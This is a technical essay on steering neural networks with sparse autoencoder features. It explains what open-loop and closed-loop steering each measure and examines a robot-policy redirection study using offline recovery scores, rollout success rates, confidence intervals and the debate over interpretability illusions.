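# Closed-loop and open-loop steering with sparse autoencoder features: what each measures and when the results can be trusted

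## Steering with sparse autoencoder features, and the two meanings of closed loop

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that expresses the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular bridge, an error in a piece of code or the position of a robot's gripper. Steering with SAE features means changing some of them while the larger network runs, to change what the network does. Researchers have tried it on language models, robot policies and a music model.

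Papers on these experiments often use the terms "open loop" and "closed loop", but research groups define them differently. One group may use "closed loop" to mean that it corrected the steering strength while the system ran. Another may mean only that it let the system carry out a whole task instead of scoring a single output. A reader who confuses these meanings will misjudge what a success rate of, say, 90 percent is evidence for.

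### Activations and features

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in them. The list for one token after one layer is an activation, written $x$ here. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open language model, $x$ holds 4,096 numbers. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. It has the same kind of activations, with extra tokens for the robot's state.

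The single numbers in $x$ seldom mean anything on their own. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and start from a hypothesis about why: the network represents more concepts than $x$ has numbers, each concept has a direction in the space of activations instead of a slot of its own, and only a few concepts are present at any one time. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder computes one value per feature,

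$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

The number $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The feature's decoder direction, $d_i$, is the vector it contributes to the activation. The list $z$ is called the sparse code. It is usually far longer than $x$, and nearly all of its entries are zero.

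Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, trained their SAEs by minimising

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \,\|d_i\|,$$

a quantity that grows with a poor reconstruction and also with every feature in use. Other groups drop the penalty, keep the $k$ largest values in $z$ and set the rest to zero. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. They explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. Up to about a third of the variance may therefore be missing from $\hat{x}$, and an experimenter has to do something about the missing part, the reconstruction error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$.

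People usually name a feature by collecting the texts or images on which the encoder's output $z_i$ is largest and describing what they have in common. Steering uses the decoder instead, by pushing along $d_i$. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. The training objective does not guarantee that pushing along $d_i$ will produce what $z_i$ detects. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that even in their own examples, a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model.

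### Adding, scaling and removing a feature

Take a toy activation with two numbers, $x = (3, 1)$, and an SAE with no bias and three features, whose decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the encoder returns $z = (2, 0, 1)$. The reconstruction is then $2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$, and the error is $(0.4,\ 0.2)$. Experimenters commonly change a feature such as $d_3$ in one of these ways:

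- They add its decoder direction. With a steering strength $\alpha$ of 5, the activation becomes $x + 5\,d_3 = (6,\ 5)$.
- They scale its value. Tripling $z_3$ from 1 to 3 adds $2\,d_3$ and gives $(4.2,\ 2.6)$.
- They set it to zero. This subtracts $1\,d_3$ and gives $(2.4,\ 0.2)$.

Feature 2 is inactive in this example (its value is zero), so scaling or zeroing it does nothing, while adding $5\,d_2$ shifts the activation as much as it would if the feature were active. Addition can therefore introduce a concept that was absent, whereas zeroing can only reveal what a feature was already contributing. A common variant, clamping, sets $z_i$ to a chosen value $c$ regardless of its previous value, which is equivalent to adding $(c - z_i)\,d_i$.

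All of the edits above leave the error alone, and there is a good reason for that. An experimenter could instead edit $z$, decode it and pass the result to the next layer. With feature 3 at zero, the decoder returns $(2, 0)$. Compared with the original $(3, 1)$ the activation has moved by $(-1, -1)$, but removing the feature accounts for only $(-0.6, -0.8)$ of this. The other $(-0.4, -0.2)$ is the loss of $\varepsilon$, which has nothing to do with feature 3. Templeton and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting $x$ into reconstruction and error, editing the reconstruction, and adding the unchanged error back. With $z'$ for the edited code,

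$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + \big(x - \hat{x}(z)\big) = x + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i .$$

The decoder bias cancels, everything the SAE failed to capture stays in place, and the activation changes only by the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions. With no feature edits, $x'$ equals $x$ and the model runs as usual. A study that replaces the activation with the reconstruction lacks this property, so it also needs a baseline in which the model runs on unedited reconstructions.

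The strength $\alpha$ can be interpreted only if its units are known. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds 5 times a decoder vector while a language model generates text. Templeton and colleagues instead express the strength as a multiple of the feature's largest value on the SAE's training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, and found that interesting results usually required going beyond the feature's natural range, while extreme values of around ±100 typically led to nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. How far the edit moves the activation also depends on the length of $d_i$, so a strength of 5 may move it twice as far for one feature as for another. He and colleagues prevent this by rescaling all their decoder vectors to length one. Templeton and colleagues apply the edit at every token, including those of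 the prompt, while the weight-regularization study applies it only during generation.

### What closes the loop

The term "closed loop" comes from control engineering. A heater on a timer runs in open loop, while a thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature, comparing it with a target and adjusting the heater. In this sense, steering is closed loop if a controller recomputes the strength during the run from a measured error. We call this feedback steering. If the experimenter sets the rule and strength beforehand, we call it fixed steering.

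Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the words this way. At every time step they subtract the measured value of, for instance, the height of a robot's arm from a target value, and a controller turns the difference into a new strength. Steering with a constant coefficient is what they call open loop. (They steer neurons inside the policy instead of SAE features, but the distinction is the same.)

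The other meaning of "closed loop" describes the test. An offline evaluation scores single predictions on fixed inputs, so no output affects a later input. A rollout evaluation scores a whole episode or generated text. In a rollout, the robot's movement changes the camera image used for the next prediction. Similarly, a language model predicts each token from text that includes the tokens it has already generated. Roboticists call a rollout evaluation closed loop regardless of how the experimenter sets the steering strength. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations.

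| | Offline evaluation: no output affects a later input | Rollout evaluation: outputs shape later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed steering**: the strength follows a preset rule | Add one vector to a robot policy's activation and score the single motion it predicts from a stored camera image | Apply the same vector throughout an episode, let the robot act, and score whether it completes the task |
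| **Feedback steering**: a measured error corrects the strength | Correct the strength from layer to layer inside one pass through a language model and score the one word it predicts | Measure the arm's height after each movement, reset the strength from the gap to a target height, and score the episode |

Most of the confusion comes from fixed steering in a rollout. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) picks a set of features before the test, then applies the same edit at one word of the instruction for the whole episode, without retuning. The paper calls this closed-loop steering because the robot acts on its predictions. Babu and colleagues also ran their constant-coefficient baselines through whole robot tasks, but they call those open loop. Each usage is standard in its own field, so readers can't tell from the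 phrase "closed-loop steering" alone whether anyone corrected the steering during the run. The same ambiguity applies to text generation with a constant steering strength, as in the weight-regularization study, although fewer people use the term there.

A rollout contains a feedback loop even when the steering itself doesn't use feedback. The policy receives a new image at every step and can compensate for the edit, much as it would for a bump to the arm. The effects of an edit too small to matter in one prediction can also accumulate and change how the episode ends. An effect measured offline may therefore shrink or grow in a rollout, and there is no general rule for which. The offline score isolates the edit's effect on the next output, while the rollout score measures its effect over the whole episode, which is what someone who wanted to use the edit would care about.

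Some methods are closed loop in both senses. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers one SAE feature of a robot policy along a fixed direction and chooses the strength anew at each of the robot's decisions. It compares how the feature's value has changed so far in the current run with how it changed in earlier successful and failed runs. If the current run resembles the failures, the method picks the strength that should bring the feature's history closest to the successes. Otherwise, the strength stays at zero. The paper's phrase "closed-loop task success" refers to the rollout, however, and would also apply if the strength were constant.

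Loops can also differ in the steps they run over. In the work of Babu and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues, the steps are moments in a robot's task. In *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), they are the tokens of a text. The method measures how well each token's activation aligns with the target direction, and raises the probability of steering when recent tokens have aligned too little. Every push has the same size, so the error controls how often the method steers, not how hard. It is still reasonable to count this as feedback steering, because the amount of steering over a stretch of text depends on a measured error.

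Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, accumulates the error from layer to layer. This loop finishes before the model produces each token, so it corrects an activation and not yet a behaviour. Nguyen also interprets popular steering methods as simple controllers, which would blur the line between fixed and feedback steering. By the definition above, however, a vector still counts as fixed if no measurement from the run can change it.

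*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is another borderline case. It criticises existing SAE steering for having no feedback signal during generation, and trains a policy to select one of about 16,000 features for each token. The choice depends on the current state of the text, but unlike a thermostat, the method has no target value and measures no error from it.

When a controller measures an activation, as in the work of Eshraghi and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues, it can hold that activation exactly at its target without producing the intended behaviour. Evidence that steering worked then has to come from outside the loop, such as a judge's assessment of the text or whether the model completes the task.

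### Four claims a steering result may support

Experimenters use steering results to back claims of very different strength. Four of them recur, and each is harder to earn than the one before it:

1. The edit changes the score.
2. The effect is specific: it is larger than the effect of random or other directions pushed by the same amount.
3. The effect is selective: the target behaviour changes, while other behaviour and abilities stay in place.
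4. The feature's label names what changes, and does so on new inputs too.

A rollout does not by itself move a result down this list. If a robot goes for the wrong fruit in nine out of ten episodes under a fixed edit, that shows the edit changes the score under realistic conditions. It doesn't show whether a random push of the same size would have the same effect, which also has to be tested in a rollout.

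**Changing the score.** Here the comparison is with an unsteered run on the same inputs, which is complicated when outputs vary by chance. In the weight-regularization study, a language model (GPT-5.1) rates from 1 to 5 whether the steered text relates differently to the feature's concept than the unsteered text does. A 3 means no difference, and a 4 or 5 counts as successful steering. Because the model samples its words at random, two unsteered texts for the same prompt would also differ, and the judge would presumably give some of those pairs a 4. Rating unsteered texts against each other would give the success rate expected from chance alone. This matters less for the study's comparison of two kinds of SAE under the same judge than for interpreting the success rate as an absolute number.

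Robot experiments have a related problem because trials are expensive and therefore few. A difference between eight and six successes in ten trials could easily be due to chance. An experimenter who tries many features or strengths and reports the best one needs to compute its final score on new inputs, because chance accounts for part of its lead in the search.

**Specific effects.** Any sufficiently large push disturbs a network. A steered model may write less toxic text because it has stopped writing coherent text, and a robot that fails after losing a feature might have failed after any change of that size. The remedy is to push equally far in some other direction. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, build this into their score. For every prompt they generate one text without steering, one with the feature, and one with a random direction of the same length. A judge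 rates each text from 0 to 4 for how far it expresses the target concept. With $T$ for the average ratings, the score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{feature}} - \max(T_{\text{base}},\, T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right).$$

The score measures only how far the feature exceeds the better of the two controls. If the feature gets 3.0, the unsteered model 0.4 and the random direction 0.6, the score is 60.

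A random direction is a fairly weak baseline, though. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the network uses, so steering along it may have little effect for its size. Steering equally far along other features from the same dictionary is a stricter comparison. Tests of feedback steering also need to control for the amount of steering, because a controller changes both how much steering the model receives and when. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore hold the share of steered tokens equal across their methods.

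Whether a feature's effect is specific is a separate question from whether the SAE was needed to find a steering direction. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which a feature had steered Claude 3 Sonnet successfully. For each, they built a comparison vector from a few example texts by subtracting the average activation on counterexamples from the average on examples. The comparison vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases and gave no useful steering in the other five. The researchers had chosen the seven cases because the feature worked, and they tuned the comparison vector's strength by hand. They say a rigorous comparison is still to be done. Even if the comparison vector had worked better every time, the feature's effect could still have been specific, and the result would only have shown that there was an easier way to find a direction.

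**Selective effects.** Showing that an edit is selective requires also measuring what it should leave unchanged. For a feature that raises refusals of harmful requests, this includes the refusal rate on harmless requests and some tests of general ability. Side effects are expected because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions must have directions that overlap. In the toy example, a push along $d_3$ is also partly a push along $d_1$. Tan and colleagues have their judge rate whether the steered text still follows the instruction and flag degenerate text, but neither enters the steering score, so a high steering score is not evidence of selectivity. Side effects must also be measured at the same strength as the main effect, since it is easy to find a large effect at a high strength and intact abilities at a low one.

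Interpretability researchers mostly want to show that a feature's label is correct. Testing this requires inputs that were not used to choose or name the feature, preferably ones on which rival labels predict different outcomes. Templeton and colleagues give a good example, a feature that is active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typing errors in English prose. This pattern is evidence about what the feature detects. When they then clamped the feature to a high value on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to a negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the program would have had without the bug. The label "misspelled words" would have predicted both results poorly. They also report a third effect, in which the model rewrites the code without the bug, but say it is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

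*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* tests robot steering in mirrored scenes. Features that redirect the arm from a banana to an apple in one layout must do so again when the two fruits are swapped, a test that a feature for "the left side of the table" would fail. The study also uses activation patching, which replaces the activation with the one the model had when the instruction named the other object. The effect of patching indicates how large an effect to expect from steering if the chosen features capture what matters at that point in the network.

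A feature that detects a concept well may be much less effective at steering. Tan and colleagues had ten AI agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best matched each of 20 concepts. On telling texts about the concept from confusable ones, the best agent scored 92.91 out of 100, close to the 98.92 of reference features chosen by experts. On steering, the best agent scored 31.47, roughly half the reference features' 57.75, although some of the reference features came from public collections of steering presets, which gives them an advantage on this measure.

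## Redirecting a robot to another object: one predicted motion against whole episodes

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, the study with the mirrored fruit scenes, tested one kind of edit both offline and in rollouts, so its results give some idea of how well an offline score predicts what a robot then does. The policy was MolmoAct2, an open VLA. In pre-training, it learns to predict tokens that describe the next second of motion (*MolmoAct2*, 2026). Roboticists call such a stretch of predicted motion an action chunk.

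The basic task is to send the robot to the wrong object. A banana and an apple lie at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction names the banana. Without changing the images or the instruction, the researchers edit the activations so that the arm reaches for the apple. Because the objects are far apart, the first action chunk shows where the arm is heading, and the offline test scores only this chunk. In the rollouts, the robot must also grasp the apple and put it in a basket.

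### Features with more than one direction

The researchers mainly wanted to compare SAEs with block-sparse featurizers. An SAE feature has one decoder direction, so all it can express is how much of something is present. Fel, Kowal and Byun explain in a blog post why this may be too little, using the concept of a tree. A tree can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a pine, and it is a tree in every case. A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature several directions that switch on and off together. With three directions, block $g$ adds

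$$z_{g,1}\,d_{g,1} + z_{g,2}\,d_{g,2} + z_{g,3}\,d_{g,3}$$

to the reconstruction. The length of the vector $(z_{g,1}, z_{g,2}, z_{g,3})$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block can distinguish the birch from the pine. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which introduced the method on vision models, reports that the concepts it recovers are typically two- to four-dimensional. An SAE can represent the same variation, but it has to spread it over several features, and nothing in the dictionary marks them as belonging together.

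The comparison is fair to the SAE in most respects. The researchers trained both kinds of dictionary with the same code on the same data, about 50 million activations per layer, with each image, text and state token kept separate. Earlier SAEs for robot policies often used averages over tokens, or far less data. The budgets also match, with 63 active features per token for the SAE and 21 active blocks of three for the block featurizer. The SAE is the same method with a block size of one, so its feature values can be negative, unlike those of the ReLU encoder described earlier.

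### Where and how they edited

The researchers first used activation patching to find out where the policy represents its target. At three places, copying in activations from the condition that targets the other object sent the arm to that object. They then tried to get the same result by changing only a few features at each place:

- **The noun token, layer 3.** This is the word "banana" in the instruction. The edit replaces what the selected features contribute with what they contribute when the instruction says "apple". The researchers call it the semantic edit.
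- **Image tokens, layer 7.** The visual edit takes the selected features' values from the mirrored scene, patch by patch, in a fixed window of 63 of the external camera's 196 image patches. The window covers the part of the table where the objects lie.
- **The action-readout token, layer 23.** Here the model represents where the arm should go. The geometric edit adds one fixed vector.

Trying every subset of a dictionary's features would take far too long, so the search is greedy. It ranks the features by how much their values differ between the original and the redirected condition, and adds them to a set until the set reproduces at least 75 percent of the patching effect. Then it removes features one at a time, as long as the set still reproduces that much of the effect. The resulting set is small but may not be the smallest possible.

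The researchers fixed each set before scoring it on inputs outside the search, which differed by edit. They tested the semantic edit on the mirrored layout with the same two objects, and the visual edit on the instruction that names the other object. Only the geometric edit was tested on a new pair of objects, with each of the 13 pairs held out in turn. Two layouts and two possible instructions per pair give 52 comparisons.

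### The recovery score

MolmoAct2's predicted motion depends partly on random noise, so the researchers average the endpoint of the action chunk over six fresh noise seeds. They do this for the unedited policy, the steered policy and the patched policy. Let $\Delta x_{\text{steer}}$ be the shift of the endpoint that steering causes, and $\Delta x_{\text{patch}}$ the shift that patching causes. The recovery is

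$$R = 100 \times \frac{\Delta x_{\text{steer}} \cdot \Delta x_{\text{patch}}}{\|\Delta x_{\text{patch}}\|^2}.$$

Suppose patching moves the endpoint by $(10, 0)$ cm, straight toward the apple, and steering moves it by $(8, 3)$ cm. The dot product is $8 \times 10 + 3 \times 0 = 80$ and the squared length of the patching shift is 100, so the recovery is 80 percent. The 3 cm of sideways movement doesn't affect the score. Steering shifts of $(8, 0)$ and $(8, 30)$ would also get 80 percent, though the second would probably send the gripper past the apple. The score also has no upper limit, and a shift of $(12, 0)$ gets 120 percent. An overshoot in one scene can therefore offset a shortfall in another when the researchers average over scenes.

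A recovery of 100 percent means that steering did as well as patching along the patching direction, but the robot might still not get the apple. The percentages for the three edits are also measured against different patches: the noun token alone for the semantic edit, all 196 image tokens for the visual edit, and all 79 text tokens for the geometric edit.

### Offline, the two dictionaries come out close

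The table gives the average recovery on held-out inputs, with the average number of features in brackets. The last column is for a variant of the block featurizer whose training gives more weight to reconstruction errors that would change the predicted motion.

| Edit | SAE | Blocks | Fisher-weighted blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic (noun token) | 81.9% (3.50) | 83.8% (2.15) | 78.9% (2.56) |
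| Visual (image tokens) | 97.3% (36.25) | 84.6% (20.40) | 88.3% (16.33) |
| Geometric (action-readout token) | 98.2% (1.00) | 99.7% (1.00) | 83.9% (1.08) |

In the geometric result, one vector at one token does nearly as much as patching 79 tokens. The search found a working set in all 52 comparisons for every entry except the semantic edit with Fisher-weighted blocks, where it failed twice. The average for that entry excludes the two failures.

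The near-tie on the semantic edit is less informative than it looks because the search stops soon after a set of features passes 75 percent, whichever dictionary it uses. Two dictionaries of quite different quality could both end up a little above 75 percent, with the worse one needing more features to get there. The researchers therefore treat the number of features as a separate result, and by this measure the blocks do better on the semantic and visual edits.

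Whether the block edits are smaller than the SAE's depends on whether one counts blocks or directions. Each block has three directions, so the semantic edit's 2.15 blocks amount to up to about 6.5 directions, against 3.5 for the SAE. The visual edit uses about 61 directions, against 36. Counting blocks makes sense for judging how many things a person has to understand to follow the edit, but the SAE's edits overwrite less of the activation.

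### In rollouts, they come apart

For the rollouts, the researchers used only the semantic edit, on three pairs of objects. They repeated the search for each pair and direction on both mirrored layouts, then fixed the feature sets. The instruction was longer ("pick up the banana and put it in the basket"), and the positions of the objects and the basket changed at random between trials. The edit stayed the same throughout each episode, so in the two-by-two table above this is fixed steering with rollout evaluation.

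| Outcome in 60 trials | SAE | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the redirected object | 53 (88.3%) | 60 (100%) |
| Grasps it | 50 (83.3%) | 58 (96.7%) |
| Puts it in the basket | 45 (75.0%) | 56 (93.3%) |

The semantic edits differed by 2 points of recovery offline, but by 18 points of task success in the rollouts. In seven of the 11 extra failures, the robot never went for the object it was redirected to. One more failure came at the grasp, and three came between the grasp and the basket.

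There are several possible reasons why the offline score was such a poor guide to the failures. Recovery is an average distance, whereas a trial succeeds or fails. An edit that recovers 82 percent every time and one that alternates between 110 and 54 percent have the same mean, but the second may well fail in half its trials. The offline score also covers only the first action chunk, and eight of the SAE's 15 failures happened after the robot had correctly moved toward the new target. An incomplete edit, which leaves some banana features active at the noun token, could conceivably matter more at close range than during the first reach, but the study doesn't test this.

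The comparison is also limited as evidence about offline scores in general. The offline averages come from 13 pairs of objects, while the rollouts cover three pairs and use feature sets from a separate search. The researchers don't report the recovery of the six sets they used on the robot for each dictionary. The SAE's set for one of the pairs may have scored poorly offline, in which case the offline score would have been a warning. The results show only that the average recovery in the 52 comparisons was a bad guide to the size of the gap.

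For the visual edit, the SAE scores almost 13 points higher offline, but whether this advantage would hold on a robot is unknown because the researchers did not run the visual and geometric edits in rollouts. They say robust versions would have to track moving image regions and adapt to the robot's state. The visual edit copies patches into a fixed window, and the arm will have moved into that window after the first second or so. The geometric edit adds one vector, chosen to shift the first motion, and the shift that is right at the start of a reach is probably wrong near its end. Both edits would need a rule that takes measurements during the run, as feedback steering does. Editing the noun token is easier because the word stays in the same position throughout the run.

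### How sure is the gap?

A success rate from 60 trials is only an estimate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95 percent Wilson interval. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For the SAE's 45 successes this gives about 63 to 84 percent, and for the blocks' 56 successes about 84 to 97 percent. Combining the two intervals with Newcombe's method gives a difference of about 5 to 31 percentage points. So the blocks very probably did better with these edits, but the data are about as consistent with a small advantage as with a large one.

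The number of trials matters a lot here. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, gives an example with almost the same gap, in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83.3 percent) and another in 11 of 17 (64.7 percent). The guide starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, and calculates an 11 percent probability that the second policy is actually better. The same calculation for 56 and 45 successes in 60 trials each gives less than 1 percent.

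However, pooling the 60 trials hides some structure. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on memory in robot policies, pools its trials in a similar way and notes that this treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable. Outcomes in the redirection study are not quite exchangeable, because all ten trials in one direction use the same feature set, so one poor set can spoil all ten. The results by direction are as follows.

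| Named object → redirected object | SAE: goes for it | SAE: in basket | Blocks: goes for it | Blocks: in basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple → banana | 10 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Banana → apple | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Cable → bowl | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Bowl → cable | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Towel → mouse | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Mouse → towel | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Steering from the towel to the mouse accounts for six of the SAE's 15 failures. It was also the hardest direction for the blocks, and both searches needed the most features for it, four each. Ten trials alone are weak evidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, gives Wilson intervals of 17 to 69 percent for four successes out of ten and 49 to 94 percent for eight. Without this direction, the SAE would have succeeded in 41 of 50 trials and the blocks in 48 of 50, a gap of 14 percentage points.

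But dropping the worst result after seeing it biases the comparison against the blocks, which also lead in the other five directions, though only by one or two trials each. If we treat the six directions as the sample, the average lead is 1.8 trials in ten, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.1, which is close to the pooled result. Three pairs of objects are still too few to generalize to others.

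Counting the stages of a task separately also helps when trials are few. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, found that graded measures of progress distinguish two robot policies sooner than success or failure alone. In the redirection study, the stages also help separate steering errors from the robot's ordinary handling errors. The blocks sent the robot to the redirected object in all 60 trials, so their four failures came at the grasp or afterwards. An unsteered robot would presumably also drop a towel sometimes. The researchers report no success rate for the unsteered policy on these tasks, and none for patching the whole noun token in a rollout. Either rate would show how close the blocks' 93.3 percent is to the best result that could be expected.

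### The missing random control

The paper describes no steering run with random features, offline or on the robot. It therefore supports the first of the four claims set out earlier (the edit changes the score) but lacks the usual test of the second (the effect is specific).

Random disruption is probably less of a concern here than in an experiment where the robot merely fails. A random push may well stop a robot from picking up the banana, but it is unlikely to make the robot pick up the apple and carry it to the basket. A more serious concern is that the edit garbles the noun and the robot then grabs whichever object it prefers. With two objects on the table, that might produce the redirected choice about half the time. The SAE's 53 successes out of 60 (an interval of 78 to 94 percent) and the blocks' 60 out of 60 (94 to 100 percent) are both well above half. Each pair of objects was also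 tested in both directions, so a fixed preference for one object can't explain success in both.

The exception is again the SAE's edit from the towel to the mouse. The robot went for the mouse in six of ten trials, about what one would expect if the policy had lost all information about the noun. A control would be most useful here. It could copy in the same number of features, chosen at random from those active at the noun token, or push equally far in some other direction (the next section covers controls of equal size).

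The rollouts offer some evidence that the edit is selective. The robot still followed the second half of the instruction, usually putting the wrong object in the specified place. It is an open question whether the same edit would interfere with instructions about other things.

### What copying in the other instruction's features can prove

The semantic edit takes its values from a run in which the instruction said "apple". Writing $S$ for the set of selected features, and using the names of the fruits to mark the two runs, the activation at the noun token becomes

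$$x' = x^{\text{banana}} + \sum_{i \in S} \big(z_i^{\text{apple}} - z_i^{\text{banana}}\big)\, d_i .$$

If $S$ contained the whole dictionary and the dictionary reconstructed activations perfectly, $x'$ would equal $x^{\text{apple}}$. The intervention would then amount to changing the word, and we would expect the robot to go for the apple. The interesting finding is therefore how small $S$ can be. On a token with about 63 active SAE features, two to four were enough to redirect the robot most of the time. This is decent evidence that the dictionary concentrates the difference between "banana" and "apple" in a few features.

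It is weaker evidence that the model itself uses those features to decide what to reach for. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying in part of an activation can produce exactly the expected behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Its toy example is a network that outputs its input $x$. The network computes three hidden numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and then the output $y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3$. Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output (it is disconnected), and the second could affect the output but is always zero (it is dormant).

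We run the network on an input of 1, with $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and patch in the value from an input of 5, with $h = (5, 0, 5)$, along the diagonal direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ only. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The hidden numbers become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output for an input of 5, even though the third hidden number, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The first hidden number is disconnected from the output but differs between the two inputs, and the patch turned that difference into activity in the second, which is normally dormant.

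Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the patch is meant to swap its information about which name came first, so that it names the wrong person. They searched for a direction that does this inside an MLP layer, a part of the network that expands each token's activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768. The compression discards at least three quarters of the dimensions, so many directions are disconnected from the layer's output. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. With the disconnected component removed from the direction, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Patching the entire MLP layer increased the preference by 8 percent. They call this an interpretability illusion,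 because a small part of the layer seems to control something that the layer as a whole doesn't.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. Their main objection is that the test for an illusion also flags good explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third hidden number carries the signal. But the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ also has a component that the output weights ignore. Removing that component and patching along the rest, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the one faithful direction counts as mostly an illusion under the test. They conclude that such cases reflect the geometry of a network's representations and needn't mislead anyone.

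They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is poor. The patch that scored 46.7 percent changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, and they take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a consistent partial shift from a single component is significant.

The toy example can't settle the matter, and Makelov and colleagues partly concede the point about geometry. They note that after a rotation of the hidden numbers, the "illusory" direction would look like the faithful one. Their case rests on the claim that the parts of a real network, such as its MLP layers, are meaningful units, so that one may not rotate freely across their boundaries. It also rests on their finding that such directions exist even when random numbers replace the layer's weights. This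 seems to me the hardest result for the critics to explain away, since a layer of random weights has learned nothing about names. (It is also compatible with the critics' view that a search for directions is a trained model which can find something almost anywhere.)

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that patching, SAE reconstruction and similar methods commonly push activations outside the range that natural inputs produce. They distinguish harmless departures, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways, and stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made. A geometric example shows why copying coordinates from one activation into another has this effect. If natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, then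 $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models. The pathways stay inactive on every normal test prompt, so they could tell for certain when a patch succeeded through one of them. On a pronoun task, when they searched for a direction in a model with easily visible pathways, 81 to 100 percent of the search's successes ran mainly through those pathways. Searching for whatever changes the output evidently finds such routes if they exist. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches showed signs of depending on abnormal activity in single neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 percent of successes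 on one task showed such signs when the search was deliberately kept away from the genuine direction. The check may miss pathways in which only the combination of neurons is abnormal, so the problem could be more common than these figures suggest.

By these standards, the robot edits look fairly safe. They act on the activations that pass from one layer to the next, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely and recommend searching. The search could only pick features from a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations, whereas a free search can build whatever direction changes the output most. The averages also don't show the warning sign from GPT-2, a partial patch that far outdoes the full one, since all of them are below 100 percent recovery. This evidence isn't proof, though, and an activation with a few apple features among the remaining banana features is the kind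 of mixture that Grant and colleagues worry about. Blocks do better on the robot, perhaps because they exchange all three coordinates of a concept together and leave less of a mixture behind, but they also overwrite more directions, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

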